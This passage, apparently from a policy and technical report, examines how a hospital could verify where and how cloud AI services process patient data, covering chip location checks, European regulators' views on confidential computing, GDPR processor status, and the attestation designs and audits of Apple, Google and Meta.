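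US legislation could make such checks compulsory. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Under the committee's text, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that the department could choose from about four options, including delay checks and periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, also criticises the word "periodic", since an owner who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it.

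The industry's public statements and its reported private ones conflict on whether the checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could of course do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays the interview and adds that NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the bill, but the working H100 prototype and NVIDIA's software make his account plausible for a rough, country-level check.

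In July 2026 members of Congress moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed and that congressional leaders expected to release the text within days. The Act was not yet law as of 5 December.

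If it passes, it will probably also cover new American GPUs in a Frankfurt data centre, since Germany is a foreign country. But the results are meant for the exporter and the US authorities, so the hospital would not receive them. The results would also show only where the GPU is, and an operator could put a GPU that reports its location correctly in Frankfurt and process the letters on another one.

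### Copies that nobody measures

Location checks are more conclusive for chips than for data. Proving that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur also proves that it is not in Shenzhen, because a chip can be in only one place. Data can be copied without changing the original, so even if the hospital timed a reply from Frankfurt to the microsecond, it would not learn whether a copy of a patient letter was also in Virginia.

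Every method so far works only on a machine that responds. To prove that no copy of its data exists elsewhere, the hospital would have to examine every machine that might hold one, including those whose owners never reply. Even an honest provider can overlook copies in its own storage, as TikTok's late discovery of data in China showed. An operator can also run copies of the approved program in Frankfurt and Virginia and get valid reports from both. *TEE Anchor* discusses a related attack, in which someone silently redirects a customer's connection from one copy to the other.

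If the hospital encrypts each letter and controls the data key, it no longer has to find every copy, because none can be read without the key. The hospital, or a key holder it trusts, releases the key only to a VM that passes the five checks, has a certificate for the right data centre and answers the Frankfurt landmark in time. The second VM in Virginia may hold the encrypted letter and a valid report, but it fails the timing check and receives no key. The hospital only needs to know which machines have received a key, and it can keep that list itself.

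The approved program could still pass on the letter or the key, and only a review of its code can rule that out. The timing check also applies only to the moment of the reply. Some confidential VMs support live migration, which lets an operator move a running VM and its keys to another computer. The hospital can limit the damage by using a new data key for each batch of letters and repeating all the checks before it releases the next key. A VM that moves to Virginia between checks can still read the current batch but will not receive the next key.

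Key control also protects only letters sent after encryption began. If the hospital spent a year sending letters that the provider could read, anyone with a copy from that period can read it without a key. Neither new encryption nor any check on the provider's machines can show whether such a copy exists.

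## How data protection authorities have judged confidential computing

The hospital can combine attestation, a location check and its own keys to withhold patient letters from any machine it has not approved. Data protection authorities and courts decide whether this changes anyone's legal duties. The German and Swedish authorities have both examined confidential computing, and their conclusions seem hard to reconcile.

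### The German resolution

Germany's federal and state data protection authorities coordinate their positions through a joint conference, the Datenschutzkonferenz. Its resolution *Confidential Cloud Computing* (16 June 2025) examines advertisements in which cloud companies promise to keep data secret even from themselves. The authorities found that such general promises oversimplify the technology. Some sellers use "confidential computing" to mean encrypted memory, while others mean only that access to part of the memory is restricted.

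Engineers originally developed confidential computing technologies to protect customers who share a machine from one another, possibly even from a customer who has gained administrator rights. Protecting data from the operator is much harder, because the operator has physical access and many ways to manipulate the hardware and software. The authorities therefore want anyone assessing a product to define the attacker precisely and to distinguish between groups of the operator's employees and contractors.

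An operator can improve security by letting fewer employees reach the data or by making a cloned VM harder to misuse. The authorities acknowledge the benefit but do not count such steps as confidential computing, because the operator as a company still has access to the data or can obtain it. They also reject the claim that the customer gains complete control, since the operator can still interrupt the service or delete data unlawfully.

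The authorities consider data secret from the operator as a company only if it is encrypted at all times with a key that the operator can neither learn nor use. This excludes bring-your-own-key arrangements in which the provider's system can use the customer's key but cannot copy it. The operator must also prove that it can never tamper with the encryption, for example by placing itself between the customer and the VM or by replacing the customer's key with its own. The authorities also warn that a system that changes keys when data moves from storage to computation may briefly leave the data readable.

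Hardware attestation may be able to certify that an operation runs in a protected environment, but users usually receive that proof only if developers have built the application to pass it on. A hospital that buys a finished summarising service cannot add this feature itself.

The authorities accept that confidential computing can offer a great deal of security if nobody attacks the hardware physically. They say this assumption fails, for example, when the operator has to give a third party physical access to the machine, or has to hand over or replace keys or certificates on it. They do not mention governments, but a legal order is the most obvious reason an operator would have to do either.

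The authorities conclude that customers should use confidential computing as one more layer of defence. It typically protects well against other customers on the same machine and against individual insiders. However, absolute confidentiality is impossible, and a customer must in principle assume that the operator has ways to access the data. A customer can make more specific claims about protection against a clearly defined attacker, but must document the reasoning behind them. Such a resolution is not binding law, but the authorities that adopted it supervise organisations like the hospital.

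### The French agencies

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, reached a similar view on engineering grounds. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (October 2025) distinguishes four attackers.

| Attacker | ANSSI's example | ANSSI's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Another customer on the same machine | Ordinary separation should suffice; a confidential VM adds a useful layer |
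| Malicious administrator | A rogue employee or partner of the operator | Confidential computing makes attacks harder but cannot withstand targeted, active ones |
| Physical attacker | A malicious cloud provider | Outside what the hardware makers promise |
| Manufacturer or its suppliers | Someone who can copy the chip's private keys, or has great power to coerce suppliers | Also outside, including state-level attackers |

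ANSSI advises customers who fear targeted attacks by their provider to choose a provider they trust, or to use dedicated hardware in a building with controlled access. It also concludes that confidential computing alone cannot meet the requirements for protection against non-European law in section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, its certification framework for cloud services. An American operator that wants the certificate therefore cannot use TEEs to avoid the French rules on compelled access.

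Even customers facing a less dangerous attacker have practical obstacles. Like Eisoldt and colleagues, ANSSI found that customers could not verify every stage of a confidential VM's start-up on the cloud products then available. Customers can avoid this by renting a whole physical machine, but they need expert engineers to do so. They also need a company other than the operator to release the keys, so a failure at either company stops the service.

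ANSSI is especially sceptical of ready-made "confidential services", which a provider runs for many customers. It says users can never meaningfully attest such a service and should be as cautious with it as with the ordinary version. Many AI services are of this type. "Never" may be too strong, since Apple designed Private Cloud Compute so that outside researchers could check its privacy commitments, but the advice is sound for any service whose provider publishes nothing that outsiders can check.

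In March 2025, the research laboratory of France's data protection authority, the CNIL, published *Les clés pour comprendre la cryptographie*, an introduction to cryptography. It explains that cloud computing and artificial intelligence have forced cryptography to change. It gives background but does not rule on TEEs, so ANSSI's paper is a more useful guide for a French hospital.

### Volvo's trucks

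Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, runs a programme in which it works through legal questions with companies developing new services. IMY's *Trusted execution environments for connected vehicles* (30 March 2026) deals with a plan by the vehicle maker Volvo Group to analyse video and other data from its trucks on outside computers, because the trucks' own computers are not powerful enough. The video shows other road users, so IMY assumes that it contains personal data.

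A mobile network operator would supply and run the machines. Ericsson, which makes network equipment, and CanaryBit, which specialises in secure data processing, would supply the software that sets up the TEEs.

1. The truck sends its video and position over an encrypted connection to a TEE that serves only that truck.
2. Before the TEE can decrypt anything, the system checks the identity and authorisation of the truck's environment.
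3. A verifier under Volvo's control checks the TEE's attestation report against Volvo's list of approved software and settings.
4. If everything matches, the TEE receives the keys, decrypts the data and processes it.
5. When the work is finished, or if a check fails, the TEE shuts down.

IMY gave most weight to Volvo's control of the verifier and the keys. It observed that in ordinary cloud services the operator often both owns the machines and verifies them. In Volvo's setup, the operator cannot approve or influence an attestation. Volvo keeps the root keys and ties their release to a particular state of the TEE. IMY considered that having an independent third party run the verifier might make it even more independent, and that more frequent checks would expose a problem sooner.

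On this basis IMY found that TEEs may strengthen a controller's actual control over data in use and let it verify what it would otherwise have to take on trust. IMY added that TEEs do not guarantee compliance with the law, that some hardware attacks can get around them, and that customers have to trust the chip maker. Its comparison of a TEE to a safe that destroys its contents at the slightest deviation is too generous, because six months later the DDRop researchers copied the memory of a running VM without changing its attestation status.

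### Whether the operator is a processor

IMY then considered the network operator's role under the GDPR. Volvo alone decides why and how to process the data, so IMY saw little reason to call the operator a controller or joint controller. IMY found it harder to say whether the operator is a processor.

The EDPB's guidelines on controllers and processors contain examples that point both ways. A company that hosts a customer's data is a processor even if the data is encrypted and the host cannot read it. A cleaning company is not, although its staff might glimpse a document on a desk, because nobody hires cleaners to process personal data. IMY called processor status the natural starting point for a service like this one and expects it to apply to many commercial TEE services, whose providers also handle support, maintenance and incidents. It then listed factors that may weigh against it:

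- the controller runs the verifier and manages access and keys;
- the TEE is temporary and leaves no stored data to return or delete;
- the operator supplies only infrastructure and does not control what runs in the TEE;
- it has no technical means of reaching the content, and no procedures for doing so;
- it has little practical ability to help the controller meet its duties to the people in the data;
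- the controller can show that the protection works without giving the operator instructions.

The fifth factor explains the reasoning. The GDPR places duties on processors because they can affect people's rights. A road user might ask for a copy of footage that shows them, but an operator that cannot see any of the footage cannot find it.

IMY concluded that these circumstances may together weigh against calling the operator a processor. This holds only if the operator has no access path, even for support and incident handling, and Volvo can show that the barriers work in practice.

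The GDPR requires a data processing contract between a controller and its processor, with terms on matters such as instructions, security and deletion. IMY does not say so, but if the operator is not a processor, Volvo might not need this contract, and the operator would not have the duties that the GDPR places directly on processors, such as reporting a breach to the controller. The technology would then have replaced some contractual promises and the legal obligation to make them. Volvo would still want an ordinary contract, because no TEE guarantees that the service keeps running. IMY notes that the controller remains responsible for security, including any confidentiality obligations it needs to impose.

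The finding could apply to a cloud operator that only rents confidential machines to the hospital, as long as the hospital runs the verifier and holds the keys. It would be much harder to apply to the AI company, which writes, updates and fixes the program that reads the letters. That role resembles the role of the commercial providers that IMY expects to be processors. The hospital should therefore expect to need a data processing contract with the AI company, whatever hardware the program runs on.

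### How far the Swedish finding reaches

Volvo's service was not yet in operation when IMY assessed it, so nobody could confirm that the operator had no way to access the data. IMY addressed only whether the GDPR applies, what role the TEE's provider has, and which security measures may be appropriate. It did not consider transfers to third countries. It also warned that new case law or EDPB guidance could change its assessment.

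The English version is an automatic translation, and the Swedish text prevails if they differ. This matters when the conclusion depends on phrases such as "may weigh against". However, IMY's separate two-page English summary, *Use of Trusted Execution Environment*, is similarly cautious in its wording and refers to circumstances that count against processor status.

CanaryBit, which took part in the project and sells the technology, stated IMY's findings more categorically than IMY did. In the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Sweden’s Data Protection Authority Issues Landmark GDPR Guidance on Trusted Execution Environments*, it wrote that IMY had concluded that the operator "cannot be considered" a controller or joint controller. IMY had found only that circumstances in this project pointed that way. CanaryBit kept IMY's "may" on whether the operator is a processor, but it described the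 project as a "real operational deployment scenario" and wrote that the infrastructure provider cannot override the hardware's isolation. It also left out IMY's warnings about hardware attacks and the chip maker. Because of these differences, a hospital's lawyers should work from IMY's own text.

### Which attacker the authorities had in mind

The German and Swedish conclusions conflict because the authorities assumed different attackers. Sweden's IMY looked at what the network operator can do while it runs the service as planned. It described content in a TEE as extremely difficult to reach, even for someone with physical access to the device. Germany's Datenschutzkonferenz assumed an operator that is willing, or obliged, to open the machine.

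Published attacks support the German authorities' assumption that an operator could obtain the data. Researchers had already extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers by the time IMY finished its report. The assumption may still be too harsh for a Swedish network operator with no obvious reason to spy on Volvo's road footage. IMY was also answering a different question, whether the operator was a processor. A cleaning company does not become a processor just because a cleaner could break into a filing cabinet. IMY can therefore be right that the operator was not hired to process the data, even if the operator could obtain it.

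The German and Swedish authorities both want the keys beyond the operator's reach and require evidence that the protection works. The German authorities expect this evidence from the operator, while the Swedish authority, IMY, expects it from the controller. The German authorities want the operator to prove that it *never* has an opportunity to tamper with the encryption, which no operator of current server hardware could do. A German authority that applied this standard of proof to IMY's conditions would therefore probably find that the operator is a processor after all.

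### Whether unreadable data is personal data

An operator might argue that the GDPR does not apply to it because the encrypted letters are not personal data in its hands. The Court of Justice gave this argument some support on 4 September 2025 in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (C-413/23 P).

The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from people affected by one of its decisions. It replaced their names with codes and sent comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Only the Board could link a code to a person. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) argued that such data is always personal because somebody holds the key, according to Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB CJEU's contextual approach to pseudonymised data*. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) disagreed, ruling that whether data is personal can depend on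 who holds it and which means of identification that party is reasonably likely to use. Chiara (2025), in a case note, calls this the "relative approach". The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data the same way.

The EDPS won on another point. The Board had to inform people of the recipients of their data, and the Court judged this duty from the Board's position when it collected the comments. It therefore did not matter whether Deloitte could identify anyone. By the same reasoning, the hospital could not leave a recipient out of its privacy notice on the ground that the recipient sees only encrypted letters.

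The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted on 7 July, applies the judgment to companies that process information on a controller's behalf. The EDPB assesses such information from the controller's perspective, so customer records remain personal data for the agency that analyses them if the shop that supplied them can identify the customers. Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom* also interprets the draft to mean that data will probably remain personal for processors. In another of the EDPB's examples, a hospital sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute. Because the institute decides for itself how to use the extracts, whether they are personal data for the institute depends on its own ability to identify patients.

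A cloud operator has no research aims of its own, so it looks more like the agency than the institute. The argument about encrypted data then becomes circular, because the data can be assessed from the operator's perspective instead of the controller's only if the operator is not a processor, and that depends partly on whether it handles personal data for the hospital. The judgment therefore helps an operator that has already shown, on IMY's factors, that it only supplies machines, but it does not help an ordinary cloud provider.

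Even an operator assessed from its own perspective would have to consider who could obtain the key. The EDPB's draft treats decryption methods controlled by other parties as possible means of identification, and lists foreign intelligence agencies among the parties that may be relevant. It warns against relying on a party's lack of motive, since outside circumstances may force a company to identify someone or pass on data. A contractual ban on identification can only complement technical measures, because the parties can revise or disregard it. In the operator's favour, the draft also states that nobody needs to assess anonymity for a party that cannot access or process the data and has no meaningful connection to anyone who can. An operator that stores and moves the ciphertext would have difficulty meeting those conditions.

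The law may change. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify EU digital legislation, would have written parts of the judgment into the GDPR's definition of personal data. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, the EDPB and the EDPS objected that a definition should state what personal data is, not what it is not. They also opposed letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stops being personal.

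The member states sided with the data protection authorities on the definition of personal data. They agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. An explanatory note from the Council had proposed placing these standards in a new Article 29a, among the general duties of controllers and processors. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. In mid-November the Omnibus was still a proposal, so the existing definition and the Court's reading of it still applied.

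### Whether a TEE escapes use case 6

The EDPB has not decided whether an attested TEE in a third country would meet its 2021 condition that the processor work without access to data in the clear. The question does not currently arise for transfers to American companies covered by the 2023 adequacy decision, but it does for exporters that send data to other countries with problematic surveillance laws.

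The case for TEEs depends on reading "access" as access by the company. The program in the VM reads the letter, but the operator's staff and systems get only ciphertext. If the hospital has approved the program and releases its key only after attestation, an ordinary order to the operator produces nothing readable. In use case 5, the EDPB already allows processors abroad to compute on split data as long as none of them learns anything from it. This suggests that what the processor can learn matters more than where the computation takes place. The EDPB also left room for later technology, and GPUs with a confidential mode have appeared since.

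Attoresi, writing for the EDPS, partly supports this view. He expects confidential computing to make it easier to comply with the transfer rules when the cloud is in a country without an adequacy decision. He does not claim that it is sufficient, and he says it does not reliably prevent sophisticated physical attacks or attacks on the supply chain. The Confidential Computing Consortium, a trade body, goes further in *GDPR Compliance with Confidential Computing in the AI Era* (2025), arguing that the technology can satisfy the requirements for cross-border transfers and protect data even if foreign authorities try to reach it. The paper describes data in a TEE as remaining encrypted, which is true only outside the processor.

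The case against confidential computing is that a TEE in a third country would fail several of the conditions that the EDPB attached to the arrangements it did accept. To summarise a letter, the TEE needs a usable key inside a chip in that country, outside the custody that the EDPB requires for encrypted storage. The EDPB also wants encryption to withstand the recipient country's authorities, but known physical attacks on TEEs remain possible, and ANSSI treats state-level attackers as out of scope for the whole technology. If the operator and the chip maker are both American, they also answer to the same government, a concentration of power that the EDPB does not allow when data is split between processors.

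The case against relying on a TEE is stronger when the foreign state can compel the operator. In the Datenschutzkonferenz's examples of a failed assumption, the operator has to open the machine to a third party or hand over its keys, and such a state could demand much the same. An exporter that relied on a TEE there would have to show that the state's authorities could not or would not make that demand, which secret surveillance law makes difficult.

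TEEs would still have made a difference in a case like Meta's, because an operator that holds only ciphertext could not answer a routine section 702 request with readable data. The agency would instead need a targeted operation against the hardware, which greatly reduces what it can collect in bulk. However, the EDPB's conditions for effective measures do not distinguish between a routine order and a difficult one.

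The Swedish reasoning could support a more radical argument. Only a controller or processor can receive a transfer, so a hospital using a machine abroad might not be making one if the machine's operator is neither. Use case 6 would then not apply. IMY did not draw this conclusion, and relying on it would be risky. The argument works only if the hospital can show that the operator cannot reach the letters, which is the same point on which the TEE fails under use case 6. Even without a transfer, the hospital would remain responsible for security and would have to take the risk of foreign government access into account.

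## AI services that offer technical proof, and those that offer a contract

IMY's favourable view of Volvo's trucks depended on Volvo running the verifier itself. Hardly any users of an AI service could do that, so a company that wants to prove its promises to the public has to build the check into the phone or app that sends the request. Apple, Google and Meta have each done this to some degree. The main providers of AI to businesses mostly offer a contract and a choice of region instead. A few operators sell "sovereign" clouds, which change who owns and staffs the data centre.

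### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple holds the servers behind its phones to five requirements:

- stateless computation: a server keeps nothing after it has answered;
- enforceable guarantees: technology enforces the privacy promises, not just company policy;
- no privileged runtime access: no administrator can get into a running server;
- non-targetability: an attacker cannot single out one person's requests;
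- verifiable transparency: outside researchers can check the other four.

These match the hospital's promises about access and retention, and partly its promise about what runs. None of them concerns location.

Apple's devices send data only to servers whose software Apple has cryptographically approved, and Apple publishes the finished programs so that researchers can take them apart. It also provides research tools and, through its bug bounty programme, access to live servers in a special research mode. The device checks which program a server is running, and experts check what that program does. When Apple announced the design, the security firm Trail of Bits doubted that the expert checks would work well, and its *PCC* (2024) warned that an entirely custom and proprietary system makes outside audits much more complex.

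In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs run its most demanding models. Apple no longer owns all the machines, so it added protections that ordinary confidential computing lacks. It requires that researchers be able to inspect the host's firmware and operating system, whereas a normal TDX customer distrusts the host but learns little about it. Google Cloud says the two companies built an open-source host system for this purpose, which partly answers the 2024 criticism.

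Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the fleet, which should expose reports signed with a key stolen from a machine outside the fleet. For components that could leak user data, Apple requires evidence from at least two independent vendors, so a false certificate from Intel alone would not be enough. But Apple, Google, Intel and NVIDIA are all American, so the US government can give orders to all four. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer, so the first preview users did not have all of them.

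The accounting firm Ernst & Young has examined Apple's controls in a more traditional way. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) covers the "Private Cloud Compute Provisioning System" from May 2025 to April 2026. It applies the standard's criteria for security, processing integrity and confidentiality, but not those for availability and privacy. According to Apple, the report gives "reasonable assurance" about whether the company met its commitments. The period covered ended before Apple announced the move to Google's data centres.

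Users still rely on Apple for the phone software that performs the check. In Apple's own data centres, Apple also designs the chips and operates the servers, so defeating the check would not require a second company to collude. Users do not learn where their requests went. *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a post on Apple's developer forum, asks whether any documented data residency exists for apps with regulated users, which a hospital would need to know.

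### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's equivalent runs Gemini models in the cloud for features on users' devices. The system's ordinary processors use AMD's TEEs. The models run on TPUs, Google's AI chips, in a hardened environment that Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes as comparable to a typical TEE. Staff cannot log in to these machines, even in an emergency. An outside company's relay hides the user's network address.

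At Google's request, ten consultants from the security firm NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing the design of Private AI Compute. Their report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), describes how a phone established trust in a server at the time.

1. The phone's software contains a public key for the service, and the phone encrypts its request so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it.
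2. Google's internal key service, Keystore, holds that private key.
3. Keystore uses the key only for a server that presents a token from Borg Prime, the system that assigns work to Google's machines.
4. Borg Prime issues the token after it has checked the server's attestation report.

The phone confirmed that the server had Google's approval, while Google checked the hardware evidence against its own internal list. The operator therefore ran the verifier. This arrangement protects against a rogue administrator, because no single insider controls Borg Prime, Keystore and the TPUs. Anderson and colleagues conclude that user data is well protected unless Google, "as a whole organization", decides to access it. Google could, for instance, have Borg Prime approve a modified server that copies everything it receives.

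They regard this as unavoidable because somebody has to build the machine that reads the data, and in this case Google builds the chips. Their conclusion goes too far, because the risk also depends on what outsiders can see. A company that must publish each program before phones will accept it could still cheat, but not secretly.

The consultants found no flaw that exposed the text of requests, but their review excluded the AMD-based platform and the phone apps. They found that an attacker might, under certain conditions, identify users by timing their traffic through the relay, and rated this hard to exploit. Google responded that the traffic of many other users hides any one person.

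Google has since moved towards outside checking. In 2025 it published only hashes of its server programs and promised that experts would later be able to inspect the attestation evidence. In September, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that Google had published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of another audit. Devices will be able to verify the software before they send personal data. That would close the route through Borg Prime if researchers can also examine the recorded programs, but users would still have to trust Google's chips.

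The same update changes the retention promise. The service used to erase all context after each task, but Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a memory that persists between sessions. Google will store it encrypted, with keys that only the user's devices hold. For each request, the TEE will decrypt the memory, use it, add to it and encrypt it again, according to Pogorelec. A legal order for stored data would then produce only ciphertext. But an attack on the running machine would yield more than before, because the machine may hold context from earlier sessions during a new request.

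### Meta's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta cannot read them on its servers. Meta wanted to offer AI summaries of unread messages while still being unable to read them. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes the path a request takes.

1. The app obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it is a genuine WhatsApp client without identifying the user.
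2. It connects through a relay run by Fastly, another company. Fastly sees the user's network address but not the content.
3. Meta's systems, which do not know who the user is, choose a TEE. It runs on AMD processors, with NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs for the models.
4. The app checks the TEE's attestation report, which includes a fresh random value, and looks for proof that a log run by Cloudflare, a third company, contains the software's measurement.
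5. Only then does the app send the messages, encrypted with a key that only it and the TEE hold.
6. The TEE passes them to the models, returns the summary and keeps nothing.

The first three steps address the risk that an operator steers a chosen victim to a machine it has tampered with. If Meta does not know whose request it is routing, a tampered server receives requests from random users rather than from a particular target, such as a dissident. The protection is weaker for features that send later traffic straight to the chosen TEE, because Meta may then see the user's network address. For these features, the protection relies on random selection and limits on retries.

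Meta had two firms look for flaws. NCC Group's *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) took 115 person-days and reported 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, left one low-risk finding for later and accepted the risk of the other four. One of the fixed flaws would have let Meta identify particular users by giving them special encryption settings. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 issues, eight of them severe. Meta resolved 16 completely and four partly before launch, and left eight minor ones unresolved, with published reasons.

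Several of the severe issues are the same gaps that the hospital's checks could miss. WhatsApp's servers loaded a settings file after the hardware had taken its measurement, so a malicious insider could have added code while the report still looked correct. The reports contained no fresh value from the user's app, so an attacker who broke into one server could have reused its report indefinitely. Both firms found that the app did not check the firmware's patch level against AMD's certificate. Trail of Bits attributes the faults to Meta's implementation rather than to TEEs themselves, and expects other deployments to repeat them. This is encouraging about the hardware, but a service can have attestation, a public log and good intentions and still leave its users unprotected until competent testers have attacked it.

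The redirection weakness that the TU Dresden team reported also affected this service.

Outsiders can inspect only parts of these systems. Meta lets "eligible researchers" examine the programs, the lists of withdrawn software and the identities of approved machines. It keeps the models and system prompts private, though it logs their hashes. Meta may also withhold a program, typically for up to 90 days, if the program contains a security fix that a supplier has not announced. A researcher could therefore discover a bad release months after it had handled people's messages. Cloudflare's log is a simple list that lacks the cryptographic structure outsiders would need to prove that nobody had rewritten it. Trail of Bits notes that full reproducibility remains difficult.

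WhatsApp users can switch on reports that record what the app sent, the answer, the attestation report and Cloudflare's signature, and take them to an expert. Few will do this, and the rest rely on the app, whose source code is not public. Bakos Lang and colleagues add that Fastly and Cloudflare have contractual duties to Meta but none to WhatsApp's users, so only the fear of damage to their reputation keeps them honest towards users. Two companies that could expose Meta are its suppliers, and the technical proof rests partly on contracts that users have not signed and cannot enforce.

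| Promise | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | No proof | No proof | No proof |
| Access | Device checks attested servers; machines are Apple's or Google's | Strong against insiders; Google as a company could get round it in 2025 | App checks attested servers; machines are Meta's |
| What runs | Programs public | Hashes public since 2025; checks by devices to follow | Programs open to eligible researchers; models and prompts private |
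| Retention and purpose | Stateless by design | Stateless; encrypted memory planned | Stateless; web searches leave the TEE |

### What "EU data residency" covers

All three services work on consumer devices and in a messaging app. A hospital that wants to summarise patient letters from its records system would more likely go to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft. Microsoft sells a confidential inference service with a published policy, but these companies usually offer a regional setting and a contract.

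The label covers different things at each provider. OpenAI's guarantee for inference covers only GPU work, Microsoft's depends on which of its three options the customer picks, and Anthropic's own interface had no European option in October 2026. According to Google's cloud documentation in 2025, regional addresses for its models keep processing in a region, but the global address does not.

A claim of "EU data residency" can therefore be true even when the provider has broken its promise to keep the hospital's data in Frankfurt. Under Microsoft's EU-wide option, a letter from a Frankfurt account may go to a data centre in another member state when Frankfurt is busy. This makes no difference under transfer law, since both places are in the EU. Under the global options, the provider can send overflow anywhere it has spare machines. These options often give customers the newest models first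 or more capacity, so a developer in a hurry may choose one without asking the hospital's lawyers.

Microsoft's human reviewers for European deployments work in the EEA, but that rule covers abuse monitoring, not support or security staff. When Microsoft completed its EU Data Boundary for cloud services in February 2025, its documentation still listed cases in which data could leave the boundary, including remote access by engineers abroad and the global work of its security teams. Such access can count as a transfer even if the data is still stored in Frankfurt.

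Model companies run much of their inference on other companies' clouds, so the company operating the machines is often the AI company's subcontractor. Under the GDPR, a processor needs the controller's authorisation to use another processor. The hospital can give a general authorisation in advance, and the provider must then announce changes and let the hospital object. In practice, the provider publishes a list of subcontractors and emails customers when the list changes. If the hospital objects to a new subcontractor, its only remedy may be to stop using the service.

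Customers get evidence from the settings page, auditors' reports and sometimes a region field in each reply. The GDPR also entitles them to audits and to the information they need to check compliance, though a large provider will normally offer its existing reports before it allows a hospital's auditor on site. An auditor examines a company's controls over some months, and can find problems that attestation would not reveal, such as support staff abroad having access they should not have had, or copies left in a forgotten storage system. With attestation, the hospital can check which program will receive a particular letter before sending it, which it cannot do with an auditor's report.

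### Sovereign clouds

A regional setting does not change who owns the provider, as Microsoft France's legal director had to concede under oath. Sovereign clouds try to address ownership by putting the data under the control of a company that a foreign state cannot give orders to.

S3NS, a French company controlled by the French defence group Thales, sells Google's cloud technology from data centres in France. Google supplies the software, and S3NS's staff operate the service. ANSSI certified the service under SecNumCloud in December 2025. The scheme requires a provider to have its seat in the EU and limits shareholders from outside the EU to 24% each and 39% together. In ANSSI's view, confidential computing alone cannot meet these legal requirements.

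This structure relies on the CLOUD Act's legal test, under which a US order to Google should produce nothing if Google has no possession, custody or control of the data. S3NS can refuse an American request more easily than Microsoft's French subsidiary can, because it has no American parent to comply on its behalf. But nothing stops S3NS's own administrators from reading a letter while the model processes it, so the hospital has replaced a foreign operator with a domestic one that it must trust in the same way. It also still depends on Google's code, and a government could in principle order Google to deliver a harmful update. S3NS says it checks updates before installing them, but this helps only as far as its engineers can find well-hidden faults in Google's code.

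Other clouds labelled "sovereign" change less. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026, separate from its other regions and run by German companies that EU citizens lead. Amazon still owns those companies, so an American court would have to decide on the facts whether it controls their data, as with any American company's subsidiary in Frankfurt. The new structure does make that control harder for a prosecutor to prove.

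No EU law yet defines a sovereign cloud for all buyers. The nearest thing is the October 2025 Cloud Sovereignty Framework, which the European Commission wrote for its own purchases. It grades a service from level 0 to level 4 on each of eight objectives, including supply chain, technology, operations and exposure to foreign law. Level 4 means complete EU control with no critical dependence on anyone outside the EU. The Commission also sets a weighted score for comparing offers, in which supply chain counts for 20% and exposure to foreign law for 10%. The foreign-law grade is therefore more useful than the total to a buyer worried mainly about compelled access. In April 2025 the Commission announced a Cloud and AI Development Act, partly to secure European capacity for highly critical uses.

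The sovereign and technical approaches protect against different parties, so a hospital could combine them. If a European operator with no American parent ran attested TEEs, its own administrators would see only ciphertext, though the chips would still be American.

### Why few services offer proof

The engineering and operational work of confidential computing is a greater burden than the slowdown. Besides commissioning the audits, Meta has switched off remote login to its TEEs and lets out only log lines that engineers have approved in advance. To change what the logs contain, engineers must change the measured software and have the change reviewed. When a model server malfunctions, they have to diagnose it from approved logs, metrics and a restricted diagnostic tool. Meta also issues a new system image about every week, and must add each one to the log of released images and give it to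 researchers. A provider that treats its serving software as a trade secret would especially dislike giving researchers those images.

Hardware has also held back the largest models. The links between Meta's Hopper GPUs are unencrypted. For now, Meta relies on their speed and the lack of commercial equipment to tap them to protect them, and it is evaluating hardware with encrypted links, such as Blackwell. Google's hardware for the largest models is newer still. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported in November 2026 on Google's first confidential TPU, which pairs the chip with AMD processors. According to the article, Google probably chose AMD because its audited confidential software does not run on Google's own processors.

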